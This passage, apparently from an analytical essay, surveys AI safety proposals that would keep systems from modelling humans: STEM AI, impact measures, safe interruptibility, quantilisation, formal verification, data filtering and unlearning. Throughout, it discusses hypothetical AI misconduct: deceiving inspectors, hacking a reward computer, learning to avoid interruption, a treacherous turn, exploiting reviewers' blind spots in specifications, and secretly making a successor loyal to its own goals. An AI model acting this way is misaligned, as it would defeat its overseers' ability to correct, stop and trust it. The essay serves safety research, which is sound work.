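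Yudkowsky was interested in this restriction because it might reduce several dangers at once. Arbital lists mind crime, manipulating or deceiving programmers, runaway self-improvement, and detailed reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere. Self-improvement is included because the restriction also applies to modeling AI minds, including the system's own.

Arbital describes two ways to build such a system. One is an AI that monitors its own reasoning and may be able to rewrite itself. When answering a question might lead it to model a mind, it uses an approved, simpler model instead. For example, if it were planning an office evacuation, it would have to recognise that how quickly the stairs clear depends on people, and assume a fixed walking speed rather than simulate frightened workers. The other way is to use only algorithms that the developers understand, rule out self-improvement,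 and design each ability to be of little use for modelling people.

The self-monitoring version needs a reliable way to tell when the system is modelling a human, or anything that humans partly affect, which includes most of what happens in a city. It also needs what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies a computation is not a person. The test may reject some harmless computations, but it must never pass a person, and it must pass enough computations for the system to think.

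The version with known algorithms relies more on human monitors, who approve each new subject. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a system that tries to open a new subject involving people once a second, or 86,400 times a day. If each request took a monitor one minute, the developers would need 180 monitors working eight-hour shifts.

The genie would still need most other safety work, since it has to accept correction and carry out its tasks without causing harm. According to Arbital, the restriction could plausibly make that work significantly easier. Paul Christiano was sceptical in a comment on the article, partly because he doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine developers who had more or less solved AI control but would get into trouble if the system started thinking about people. He thought such a bug would point to a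 deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

His second point counts against a design that tries to contain a hostile system by keeping it ignorant of humans. It is a weaker objection to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits, which does not assume a hidden fault.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure that the model is not thinking about anything outside this "sandbox". The safety claim is that a model with no detailed knowledge of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

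Hubinger judges all eleven proposals by the same four criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks | Hubinger's verdict on STEM AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer alignment | Would we like a system that really pursued the training objective? | Probably not, in the extreme case |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a system that pursues that objective and not some other one? | Unclear, because the sandbox is not enough |
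| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard these problems are for machine learning, compared with language or robotics |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the system do what people want advanced AI for? | A major doubt, though problems such as protein folding could be very valuable |

Even a system that cared only about solving equations could be dangerous, because it could solve more of them with more computers, and none if people switched it off. Almost any objective gives a capable enough system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being stopped, which can put it in conflict with people. Hubinger hopes that a genuine STEM AI would never reason this way, because it would not consider anything outside its sandbox.

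However, a system that models only its sandbox can still build other systems that model the outside world. Suppose developers ask STEM AI for a better learning algorithm, a purely mathematical problem. An engineer then runs the algorithm on a shop's sales records, and it produces a detailed model of the customers. Anyone who inspected STEM AI would have found only mathematics. Something similar could happen inside a single network if training produced a component that builds new models as it runs.

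All the proposals in Hubinger's overview have trouble extending a safety guarantee from one model to the models it finds. He considers this problem particularly serious for STEM AI, whose guarantee comes entirely from not modeling humans.

Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from developing any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or allow such a search only if it is myopic. A myopic search judges an output by a fixed standard and ignores what the output will lead to. For example, a myopic theorem prover would judge a proof only by its validity and ignore whether the proof might persuade its developers to buy more computers. Hubinger hopes that either condition would be easier to enforce without human models, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one.

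The ban on search looks harder to apply. Discussing a related proposal, Hubinger doubts that anyone can cleanly separate search from modelling, since a system that can work out the best action for some purpose must be searching in some way. Many engineering questions are about finding the best option, such as which design gives the strongest bridge for a given weight of steel. Myopia would at least leave the system able to answer them.

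People's preferences affect which problems they give STEM AI and how they use its answers. *Thoughts on Human Models* concludes that people, or other systems that do not model humans, would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that do not depend on humans. This is easy for a question about the strength of a magnet, but very hard for the design of a school. The need for human preferences therefore limits what STEM AI can do more than it undermines the claim that STEM AI is safe.

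### Training in generated worlds

Kumar and Garrabrant favour training in computer-generated worlds, which would not depend on problems that people wrote. A program creates each landscape, its objects and its tasks from rules and random numbers. An agent might earn a reward for building a bridge that holds ten blocks, and the simulated physics would determine whether the bridge holds, much as the rules of chess determine who has won.

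In STEM AI, developers use interpretability tools to look for forbidden thoughts. Here, by contrast, the safety claim rests mainly on where the training data comes from. If the training world contains no people, text or ratings, the agent has little from which to learn a human model, so it is less likely to form one, though it still could.

Some generated worlds contain other minds. Another proposal in Hubinger's overview would reward simulated agents for honesty and cooperation in environments like OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. He warns that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with us, just as we might not cooperate with very different aliens. Agents that compete would also learn to predict and outwit opponents, as the poker program learned to bluff. Developers can avoid this by putting a single agent in a world with only blocks, but the agent would learn nothing about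 working safely around others.

The simulated reward also leaves out whatever the developers forgot. A bridge that holds ten blocks may dam the river beneath it, and the agent has no incentive to avoid this unless the reward accounts for the river. Once the agent works in the real world, it will also meet people and might learn about them.

### Learning a concept without learning the labeller

Many tasks involve concepts that nobody can define with a formula. To teach a system what a cracked beam looks like, developers would normally have inspectors label thousands of photographs. The system might then learn to recognise "a beam that an inspector would label as cracked". That concept includes a human model, which gives the system an incentive to deceive inspectors.

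Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has sketched a way to prevent this. Besides the labelled photographs, developers supply a second set of data, chosen to contain information about people. The algorithm looks for a concept that explains the labels but does not help to compress the second set. Compression is a test of knowledge, because data that someone can predict take fewer bits to store. If C is the learned concept and H is the data about people, the aim is roughly

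K(H | C) ≈ K(H)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description, and K(H | C) is that length for someone who already has C. Suppose that H takes a million bits. If a candidate concept reduces this to 900,000, it contains 100,000 bits of information about people, and the algorithm rejects it. A candidate that leaves the length at a million passes.

The choice of data about people is critical. If the data show people shopping and chatting but never inspecting beams, the algorithm might accept a model of inspectors' blind spots. If the data include inspectors' reports, even a correct concept of a cracked beam would help predict the reports, so the algorithm might reject it. Hobson raised the same difficulty about mutual information.

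Kosoy also acknowledges that the method keeps human models out of the finished concepts but encourages them in the intermediate calculations, where the algorithm works with data about people. She argues that this is not dangerous if those calculations are secure against hostile processes that might arise within them, but calls this a big "if".

Kosoy's sketch is part of a larger design for systems that produce tools, such as microscopic machines, which people then use themselves. The system's formal reward for the task leaves out obvious requirements, such as not killing anyone. She relies instead on the assumption that doing the task as intended is easier than carrying out any attack.

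She exploits this assumption with a technique called quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from the highest-scoring plans instead of taking the top one. Suppose a million random plans include 1,000 that do the task properly and one that hacks the scoring computer for an even higher reward. A system that takes the highest-scoring plan will always hack the computer, while one that picks at random from the top 1,000 will do so 0.1% of the time.

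Kosoy's algorithm becomes more selective only until the system performs well enough. Developers can also set a trap to test her assumption. If the system should have no internet access, they might offer the maximum reward for sending a harmless message to a particular address. Sending it should be harder than the intended solution but easier than a real attack. If the system sends the message first, it can earn no more reward, so its remaining actions are random and the developers know their security has failed.

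A human model would make attacks easier, for example by helping the system guess which employee might reveal a password. Kosoy therefore wants to exclude human models to protect the assumption that the rest of the design depends on.

### Agents that do not learn to avoid interruption

Some safety methods are defined without mentioning people. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed one in 2016, called safe interruptibility. An agent that learns by trial and error is safely interruptible if occasional interruptions do not change what it learns to do when left alone.

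Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, which earns a reward of 7, or a short route through a loading bay, which earns 10. On half of its trips through the bay, staff take control and send it back, and it earns nothing. Two common learning algorithms would assign different values to entering the bay.

| Algorithm | How it values entering the bay | Value | Route it learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
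| Sarsa | By what happens next, including the staff's interventions | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | Long |
| Q-learning | By the best action available in the bay | max(10, 0) = 10 | Short |

The robot that uses Sarsa learns to stay away from the people who might stop it. The one that uses Q-learning keeps taking the short route and gets stopped as often as before.

Neither calculation includes human preferences, but the staff need preferences to decide when to step in. The objection is right in this sense, but the method still works because the staff don't have to share their reasons.

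A more serious limit is that safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from past interruptions. An agent that plans ahead could still work out that someone is about to stop it and that this would reduce its reward. Interruption also helps only if people recognise a problem in time, and they are less likely to notice one if the system has learned what they overlook.

### Penalising side effects

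Impact measures are meant to prevent harm that nobody thought to forbid. They penalise an agent for changing the world, or its own future options, more than its task requires. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a version called attainable utility preservation. The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

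R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i after that action, and Qᵢ(s, wait) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing for one step. The formula averages the changes over the n auxiliary goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, a robot might start in the top left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns. A vase stands in the top middle cell, and the exit is at the top right. Reaching the exit adds 10 to the robot's reward, and each move subtracts 1. The exit has a glass floor tile that always cracks when the robot steps on it.

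The robot has four auxiliary goals: to stand in the bottom left cell, to stand in the bottom middle cell, to lift the vase unbroken, and to lift the tile uncracked. Each goal is worth 10 while the robot can still achieve it, however long that would take, and 0 once it can't. Moving through the vase makes two goals impossible, so the average change in value across the four goals is 20/4 = 5. Going around the vase makes one impossible, so the average change is 10/4 = 2.5.

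| Plan | Task reward | Total score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go through the vase (2 moves) | 8 | 8 − 5λ | 5.5 | 3 | −7 |
| Go around it (4 moves) | 6 | 6 − 2.5λ | 4.75 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.8 and does nothing if λ is above 2.4. Between these values, it behaves as its developers want, although no one specified that vases matter more than floor tiles.

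The formula penalises changes by their size, regardless of direction, so it also penalises gains. If one auxiliary goal were to open a locked cupboard, the formula would penalise picking up the key as much as making that goal impossible. This could discourage a powerful system from seizing computers or money, which would help with almost any goal.

Armstrong has argued that no impact measure can work without some information about human values. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Starting a war seems to have a huge impact, but it is the low-impact choice for someone who considers a yellow light in that room unimaginably terrible. Those values are absurd, but a purely abstract definition of impact cannot exclude them.

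Attainable utility preservation offers a partial answer if every auxiliary goal uses the same limited scale, as in the grid. Avoiding yellow light then counts no more than any other goal, while a war would put many goals out of reach. But the penalty still depends on which goals the developers choose. Armstrong points out that moving through a room changes its air currents as well as its vases. If the developers filled the list with goals about air currents, every step would carry a large penalty, and breaking the vase would add little to it.

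The formula also measures only what the agent itself can achieve. If a gas poisoned people without affecting the robot's four goals, the robot could release it without penalty. The developers would have to choose auxiliary goals that depend on people's safety, or protect people some other way.

Armstrong is therefore right that someone must decide which changes matter, but he accepts that this is easier than defining human values in full, because people with very different moral views agree that a robot should spare the vase and ignore the air currents. Developers could give the robot a list of such judgements without giving it a model of any human. The list would have to be longer for a robot in more varied surroundings.

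Shah was less troubled by Armstrong's formal argument. He replied that researchers often get decent results on problems where a theorem rules out a perfect general solution, and gave programming languages as an example. He objects instead that impact measures either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop the system from doing anything useful.

In the grid, a range of λ values avoids both failures. Shah in effect doubts that such a range exists for powerful systems doing important work. For example, developing a cheap new source of energy would greatly change what a system could achieve, so the penalty might be as large as for a disaster. The grid example can't settle this, because its task requires only minor damage. Impact measures look most promising for tasks with small intended effects, where a large change is a sign that something has gone wrong.

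### Proving that a system is safe

Formal verification replaces a general penalty with an exact statement of what must not happen. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in the modeled world.

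Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that overflows at 100 centimetres. In the world model, rain adds between 0 and 3 centimetres an hour, and open gates release 4. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The controller opens the gates whenever the level is above 90.

The proof has two cases. If the level is 90 or less, an hour of rain brings it to 93 at most. If it is between 90 and 100, the gates release at least 1 centimetre more than the rain adds, so the level falls. A reservoir that starts below 100 therefore never overflows under any pattern of rain, whereas tests could cover only some of the possible patterns. The proof also holds regardless of how the developers trained the controller or what the controller knows about people.

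The proof holds only if the world model is right. If a storm brings 5 centimetres an hour, the level will rise even with the gates open. The specification may also be incomplete. Releasing 4 centimetres an hour might flood a campsite downstream while still meeting the specification.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put this approach into practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people would audit the model. Other AI systems would search for proofs, and a formally verified program would check them. Developers would train the controller to be easier to verify. The goal was to limit the probability of harm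 across an infinite range of starting conditions.

Under this plan, all the AI systems can know about people. A language model with detailed knowledge of human psychology could write the proofs, but that knowledge would not help it get an invalid proof past the checker. Developers thus have the kind of independent audit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, even though the system has a human model.

Proof checkers may also give better training feedback. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says they are much harder to game than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programs had to pass only two simple tests to be rewarded.

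People still need to audit the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is developing ways for people and AI systems to write these together. A system that had learned what reviewers tend to miss could leave a gap in a specification, then supply a valid proof that the finished system meets it. Reviewers would have a better chance of finding the gap in the specification than in the finished system, because a specification is usually shorter and more explicit.

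### From power grids to software

The programme has moved away from the physical systems that would test these ideas hardest. Dalrymple planned to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one area such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as programme director, reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

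According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and chose cybersecurity as its main focus. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A separate team is applying the approach to medicine supplies. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains, and begun working with companies to build and test systems.

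The best evidence so far comes from software. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The main obstacle was the labour required, which grew quickly with the size of the system.

Proving security properties of compiled code used to take experts years, but AI may be removing that obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This shows that AI can make verification faster, but Claude learned from human text, so its success doesn't show that a system without human models could do the same work.

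Security properties are also unusually easy to specify. One example is that a program never writes outside its own area of memory, which hardly anyone would want it to do. Many other requirements are less clear. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that even a verified application may behave in ways its designers didn't expect once people use it. In response to this risk, ARIA requires the teams it funds to state their assumptions about attackers, and has a separate team attack each verified system.

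The objection about human preferences is stronger for physical systems. One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, the same baseline as in Turner's formula. But people have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann accepts that specifications reflect such choices, and the programme includes research on how the people affected could make these choices together.

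Engineers could design a reservoir controller that protects a campsite without giving it a human model. Residents near the reservoir could agree to protect the campsite, and engineers could add a maximum rate of release to the specification. That single number would be enough for the controller, but developers of a system that has to choose between a quieter neighbourhood and a shorter commute would need residents to agree on an exact trade-off for each such conflict. Otherwise, they would have to let the system predict what the residents want.

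## Can a trained system be kept from learning about people?

Engineers who write a reservoir controller's specification can decide what information about a campsite to include, but developers have much less control over what a system learns from large amounts of data. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the motives of the people who set them, especially if the puzzles were chosen to represent practical problems. How much this matters depends on what a system can learn from such traces, and on whether developers can remove them or erase what the system has learned.

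### What a room reveals about its owner

Places where people live contain information about what they want. In the main example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a woman called Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. The robot sees that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants to keep it intact.

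The algorithm compares possible rewards, written θ, by how likely each one makes the room's present state, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm calculates the probability of a history by modeling Alice with the Boltzmann pattern, in which she usually takes good actions but sometimes errs.

Suppose that Alice would break the vase on half of her walks across the room if she didn't care about it, and on 5% of them if she did. One walk that leaves the vase intact favours the possibility that she cares by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. Ten such walks favour it by about 613 to 1. The longer people have lived somewhere, the more its condition can reveal about them.

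In simulations, the robot avoided the vase. It also learned to pick apples after seeing two in a basket, although nobody had given it a task. In another test, Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run, so it used the other battery to keep it going. Two methods that penalise side effects failed this test because they treated using the battery as damage.

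However, the programmers had given the robot a model of how the room worked, the features that might matter, and the Boltzmann model of Alice. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it, because finding the vase intact there gave no evidence of her wishes. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written features with learned ones, and their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot. The snapshot came from a policy already optimal for the skill, and such a policy is easier to interpret than a person.

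These experiments are good evidence that an algorithm can extract preferences from people's surroundings, but weaker evidence that a system would do so by accident, since the researchers gave their algorithm a simple human model to start with. A system that knows Alice likes her vase would also need to know much more about her to predict which flaws she would overlook in a transit plan.

### What text and numbers reveal

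Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer people's personal attributes from text, and that anonymising the text was not an effective defence. For instance, a remark about catching a tram after a lecture may suggest the writer's city and age even if it contains no name. Deleting names and biographies from a training set would therefore leave a lot of information about people in it.

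But the models in this study had already learned from human text, so they could recognise what a tram or a lecture suggests about someone. A system trained only on equations would lack that background. The study shows how much a system that already has a human model can infer from text, but not how quickly a system without one could form it.

AI systems can also pick up traits from each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that didn't fit a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model's preference for owls increased substantially, although the training data contained no mention of owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers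 with bad associations, such as 666. They inspected many of the sequences themselves and had language models look for the hidden traits, but neither method reliably found them.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start with the same parameters, a single, small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) suggests a narrower explanation, that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network fixed.

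A person who sets a puzzle shares no parameters with the system that solves it, so human preferences cannot pass to the system by this route. The result matters more to developers who use a language model to write their training problems. Even then, for preferences to pass on, the new system would have to start from the same parameters as the language model, and such a system would usually already have that model's knowledge of people.

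One reader of the 2019 post thought leakage was almost impossible to avoid because nearly every practical concept is implicitly human, with quantum field theory perhaps the only exception. Like Armstrong, this reader thought even a measure of side effects depends on what people value.

A reply to this comment pointed out that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, and suggested more modest goals. One is a system that never investigates what kind of agent built it. Another is a system that investigates this but never infers that its designer has a small working memory. Either system could learn a lot about the products of human activity, as long as it didn't infer the weaknesses of the people who check it.

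### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a system ignorant of a subject is to delete text about it before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless facts from the same fields as a stand-in. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

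A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter second stage. In the second stage, the weaker version used another model to review the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless.

The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. They scored above chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but below unfiltered models. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

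The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them, or training the finished models further on a smaller set of texts. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and included in each prompt a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on this "open-book" test. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, made the models much worse at it. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed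 by an open-book test.

Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens about medicine. This reduced medical ability as much as deleting documents did, with less harm to other abilities. It also worked better on larger models, and for the largest, it made learning about medicine take 7,000 times as much computing power. This eases the worry that bigger models will reconstruct a missing subject from a few leftover hints, at least for a subject with a recognisable vocabulary.

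### Unlearning and removable parts

Developers can try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. Most methods do this with further training, but the knowledge often returns. According to the review in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025), attackers have recovered it by fine-tuning the model or rephrasing their questions, and even training on unrelated tasks can restore it. A system that appears ignorant of people may therefore still contain a model of them that it has stopped using.

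Shilov and colleagues developed a method that reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject from the start, confines what the model learns about the subject to that part, and then deletes that part. In their first experiment, they trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units in each layer.

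| Training text | What it can change |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled as Spanish | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as English | Only the rest, with the reserved part switched off |
| Unlabelled | The whole network |

After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero. The method still worked fairly well when much of the Spanish text was unlabelled, because this text mostly changed the part that had already specialised in Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all are tiny by current standards.

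They next trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To test how thorough the removal was, they measured how much biology text they had to retrain it on before it performed as well on biology as a normally trained model.

| Method | Biology text needed, in millions of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Unlearning after training | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
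| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Training a removable part | 92 |

The removable part gave about as much protection as the strictest filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

### From biology to people

These results don't carry over easily to knowledge of people. A filter for hazardous biology could delete less than a tenth of the text, but knowledge of people appears in novels, news and product reviews. Even a physics textbook contains information about human attention when it warns students not to forget the minus sign. A thorough filter would have to delete most of what people have written, and a model that learned to predict the rest would still be imitating human writers.

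Filters also make more mistakes when the boundary of a subject is unclear. Shilov and colleagues report that one classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Experts broadly agree on what counts as virology, but they would find it harder to say whether a recipe's advice to "hide the spinach" is about cooking or about deceiving children.

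O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. In earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. The hypothesis would explain both sets of results, but neither set of experiments was designed to test it. Knowledge of people includes precise facts, such as the name of a safety test, but also a general sense of what sounds trustworthy, which a model can pick up from almost any conversation.

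Protection against fine-tuning also depends partly on how hard the missing material is to obtain. An existing set of biology texts and test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, whereas anyone who talks to a system gives it new material about people for free. The open-book result is a serious problem for a system that works with the public, because its users would supply the missing facts in their prompts. A system that receives only equations and measurements would be better protected.

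Filtering is more promising for information about the people and procedures that check AI systems. Like information about hazardous biology, much of it is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Developers could remove descriptions of particular tests, studies of what reviewers overlook, and instructions given to raters. The system would still have a human model, but it would have to work out how its auditors differ from other people.

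In a related experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, but kept basic knowledge of the subject. This removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then had models with 6.9 billion parameters choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals.

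| Training text | Misaligned choices |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Unfiltered, with added stories of AI behaving well | 9% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the scenarios. But on a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had written no stories, misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with the added stories. The benefit of the added stories persisted after the later training that turned the models into assistants.

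This is evidence that text about AI affects how models behave, and that adding good examples can help more than removing bad ones. It doesn't show whether the filtered models knew less about their overseers. Every question described a situation and offered two actions, so a model could answer without predicting what a reviewer would miss. At least when the aim is to shape a model's tendencies, the results from Tice and colleagues give developers a reason to teach it more about good conduct instead of keeping it ignorant.

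### Christiano's objections to hiding information

In 2021 Christiano considered whether hiding information about humans from a system could prevent the instrumental policy of answering as a human judge would, since the system would have no human model to reuse. But he thought the method was probably poor, for three reasons.

The first was leakage, since tools, buildings and other human artefacts provide evidence of how people reason and which concepts they find natural. A system could use this evidence to predict people's answers, though it might not help the system answer honestly. Training could then favour a policy somewhere between answering honestly and imitating people. Christiano thought a moderate amount of leakage might be harmless, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

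Even if developers hide information about people, a system can also learn about them by being trained to answer questions. The developers have to show it some correct answers, and these reveal how people see the world. In the vault example, suppose the system knows nothing about people but receives 10,000 recordings, each labeled to show whether the diamond is there. If every label matches the camera's view, training meant to make the system honest could instead teach it to answer with what someone watching the camera would believe, rather than what it knows about the diamond.

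His third objection was to security through obscurity, as with a lock that is safe only while burglars don't know how it works. A method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system becomes less reliable as the system gets better at working them out. If the system does work them out, developers can't change human psychology the way a cryptographer can replace a stolen key.

Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the system understood people and its own training well. One possibility was to have other AI systems take part in training, which would make it harder to predict. Those systems could grow more capable along with the one being trained, while the hidden information would stay the same. He didn't rule out returning to hidden information if other approaches failed.

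His objections are strongest when developers rely on a very capable system's ignorance as the main protection. They are weaker when developers remove a few facts from the training data and also check the system in other ways, since a fact that stays hidden for even one audit can make that audit more independent.

### Testing for ignorance

Developers would also need to know whether the hiding had worked. They could test this by training a second network, the adversary, to extract facts about people from the system's internal values. They could then penalise the system during training whenever the adversary succeeds. But the adversary might answer correctly because it already knows the facts, or because it learned them while training for the test.

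Suppose the adversary is asked whether reviewers read the end of a long report less carefully than the beginning. If it answers "yes", the developers can't tell where it got the answer. In principle, they could solve this by repeating the process in many worlds, some where reviewers neglect the end and some where they neglect the beginning. An adversary that saw only the system's internal values and was right in every world must have got the answer from those values. Mutual information is defined over a range of possibilities like this, but developers have only one human species to study.

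Designers could give the adversary little time or computing power, so that it can't learn much for itself. It might then miss information that the system stores in a complicated form. Penalising the system for the adversary's successes would make this more likely, because the system could avoid the penalty by disguising that information. Kosoy's compression test has a similar weakness in practice, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly and an ordinary compression program could miss disguised information.

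The problem is easier for facts that vary between people. Developers could choose 100 reviewers with different habits, train the adversary on half of them, and test whether it can identify the other half's habits from the system's internal values. Success would be good evidence that the system had learned about those individuals. The test could help protect an audit by a particular panel, but it would not reveal knowledge of weaknesses that all reviewers share.

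Experiments on removing biology knowledge from models avoid much of the difficulty of detecting hidden knowledge by using a comparison model. The model with the removable part needed as much text to relearn biology as a model trained on the most strictly filtered text, so it probably retained little hidden knowledge of biology. An equivalent test for knowledge of people would need a capable model that had never learned about them, which is what the developers are trying to build.

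### When a more capable system starts to learn

Even a system that is ignorant of people might not stay that way. In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah accepted that a STEM AI somewhat more capable than humans would probably be unable to carry out a treacherous turn. This means behaving well while watched and acting on other goals once that is likely to succeed, and doing it successfully requires predicting how people will respond. But he was much more worried about STEM AI than about iterated amplification if developers kept making the systems more capable.

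He worried that a system seeking resources would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. A capable enough system might learn about them very quickly and then carry out a treacherous turn before anyone noticed. He hoped that training with iterated amplification would give the system the right intentions before it reached that point.

This objection applies only if the system has goals beyond solving the problems it is given and some way to learn about the outside world. A myopic theorem prover that receives no outside data meets neither condition. But developers would have to be sure that the prover is myopic and receives no such data, and the open-book results suggest that a system might be able to use information about people without further training if it gained access to it.

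Garrabrant replied that he definitely didn't want to rely on such systems forever. He imagined using them for a limited purpose, such as inventing technology that would make a safer approach possible, and said people would eventually have to account for human values. Shah agreed that the design need not work at unlimited levels of intelligence and didn't object to postponing part of the problem. Developers would still have to decide when to stop increasing a system's abilities, without a reliable test for how much it had learned about people.

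## How much capability and usefulness is lost?

A system ignorant of people could invent the kind of technology Garrabrant hoped for only if it were good enough at science and people could tell it what to invent. Shah doubted both. When *Thoughts on Human Models* appeared in 2019, he replied that avoiding human models necessarily loses a lot of performance, because a system needs a great deal of information about what people want.

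### One plan in a million

A system could behave in a vast number of ways, and its developers want only a few of them. Shah measures in bits the information needed to pick those out. Each bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

Suppose that a system could propose any of 2^20 transit networks, about a million, and that the city would be happy with only one. The developers write a specification that covers the budget, the number of passengers and the safety rules. If it is worth 12 bits, it leaves

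2^20 / 2^12 = 2^8 = 256

networks. A system that knows nothing else can only choose among these at random, and it will choose the right one once in 256 attempts. The missing 8 bits are the answers to eight yes-or-no questions that each halve the list, such as whether trains may pass the hospital at night or whether a station may replace the street market. Either someone writes the answers into the specification, or the system has to predict them from what it knows about people.

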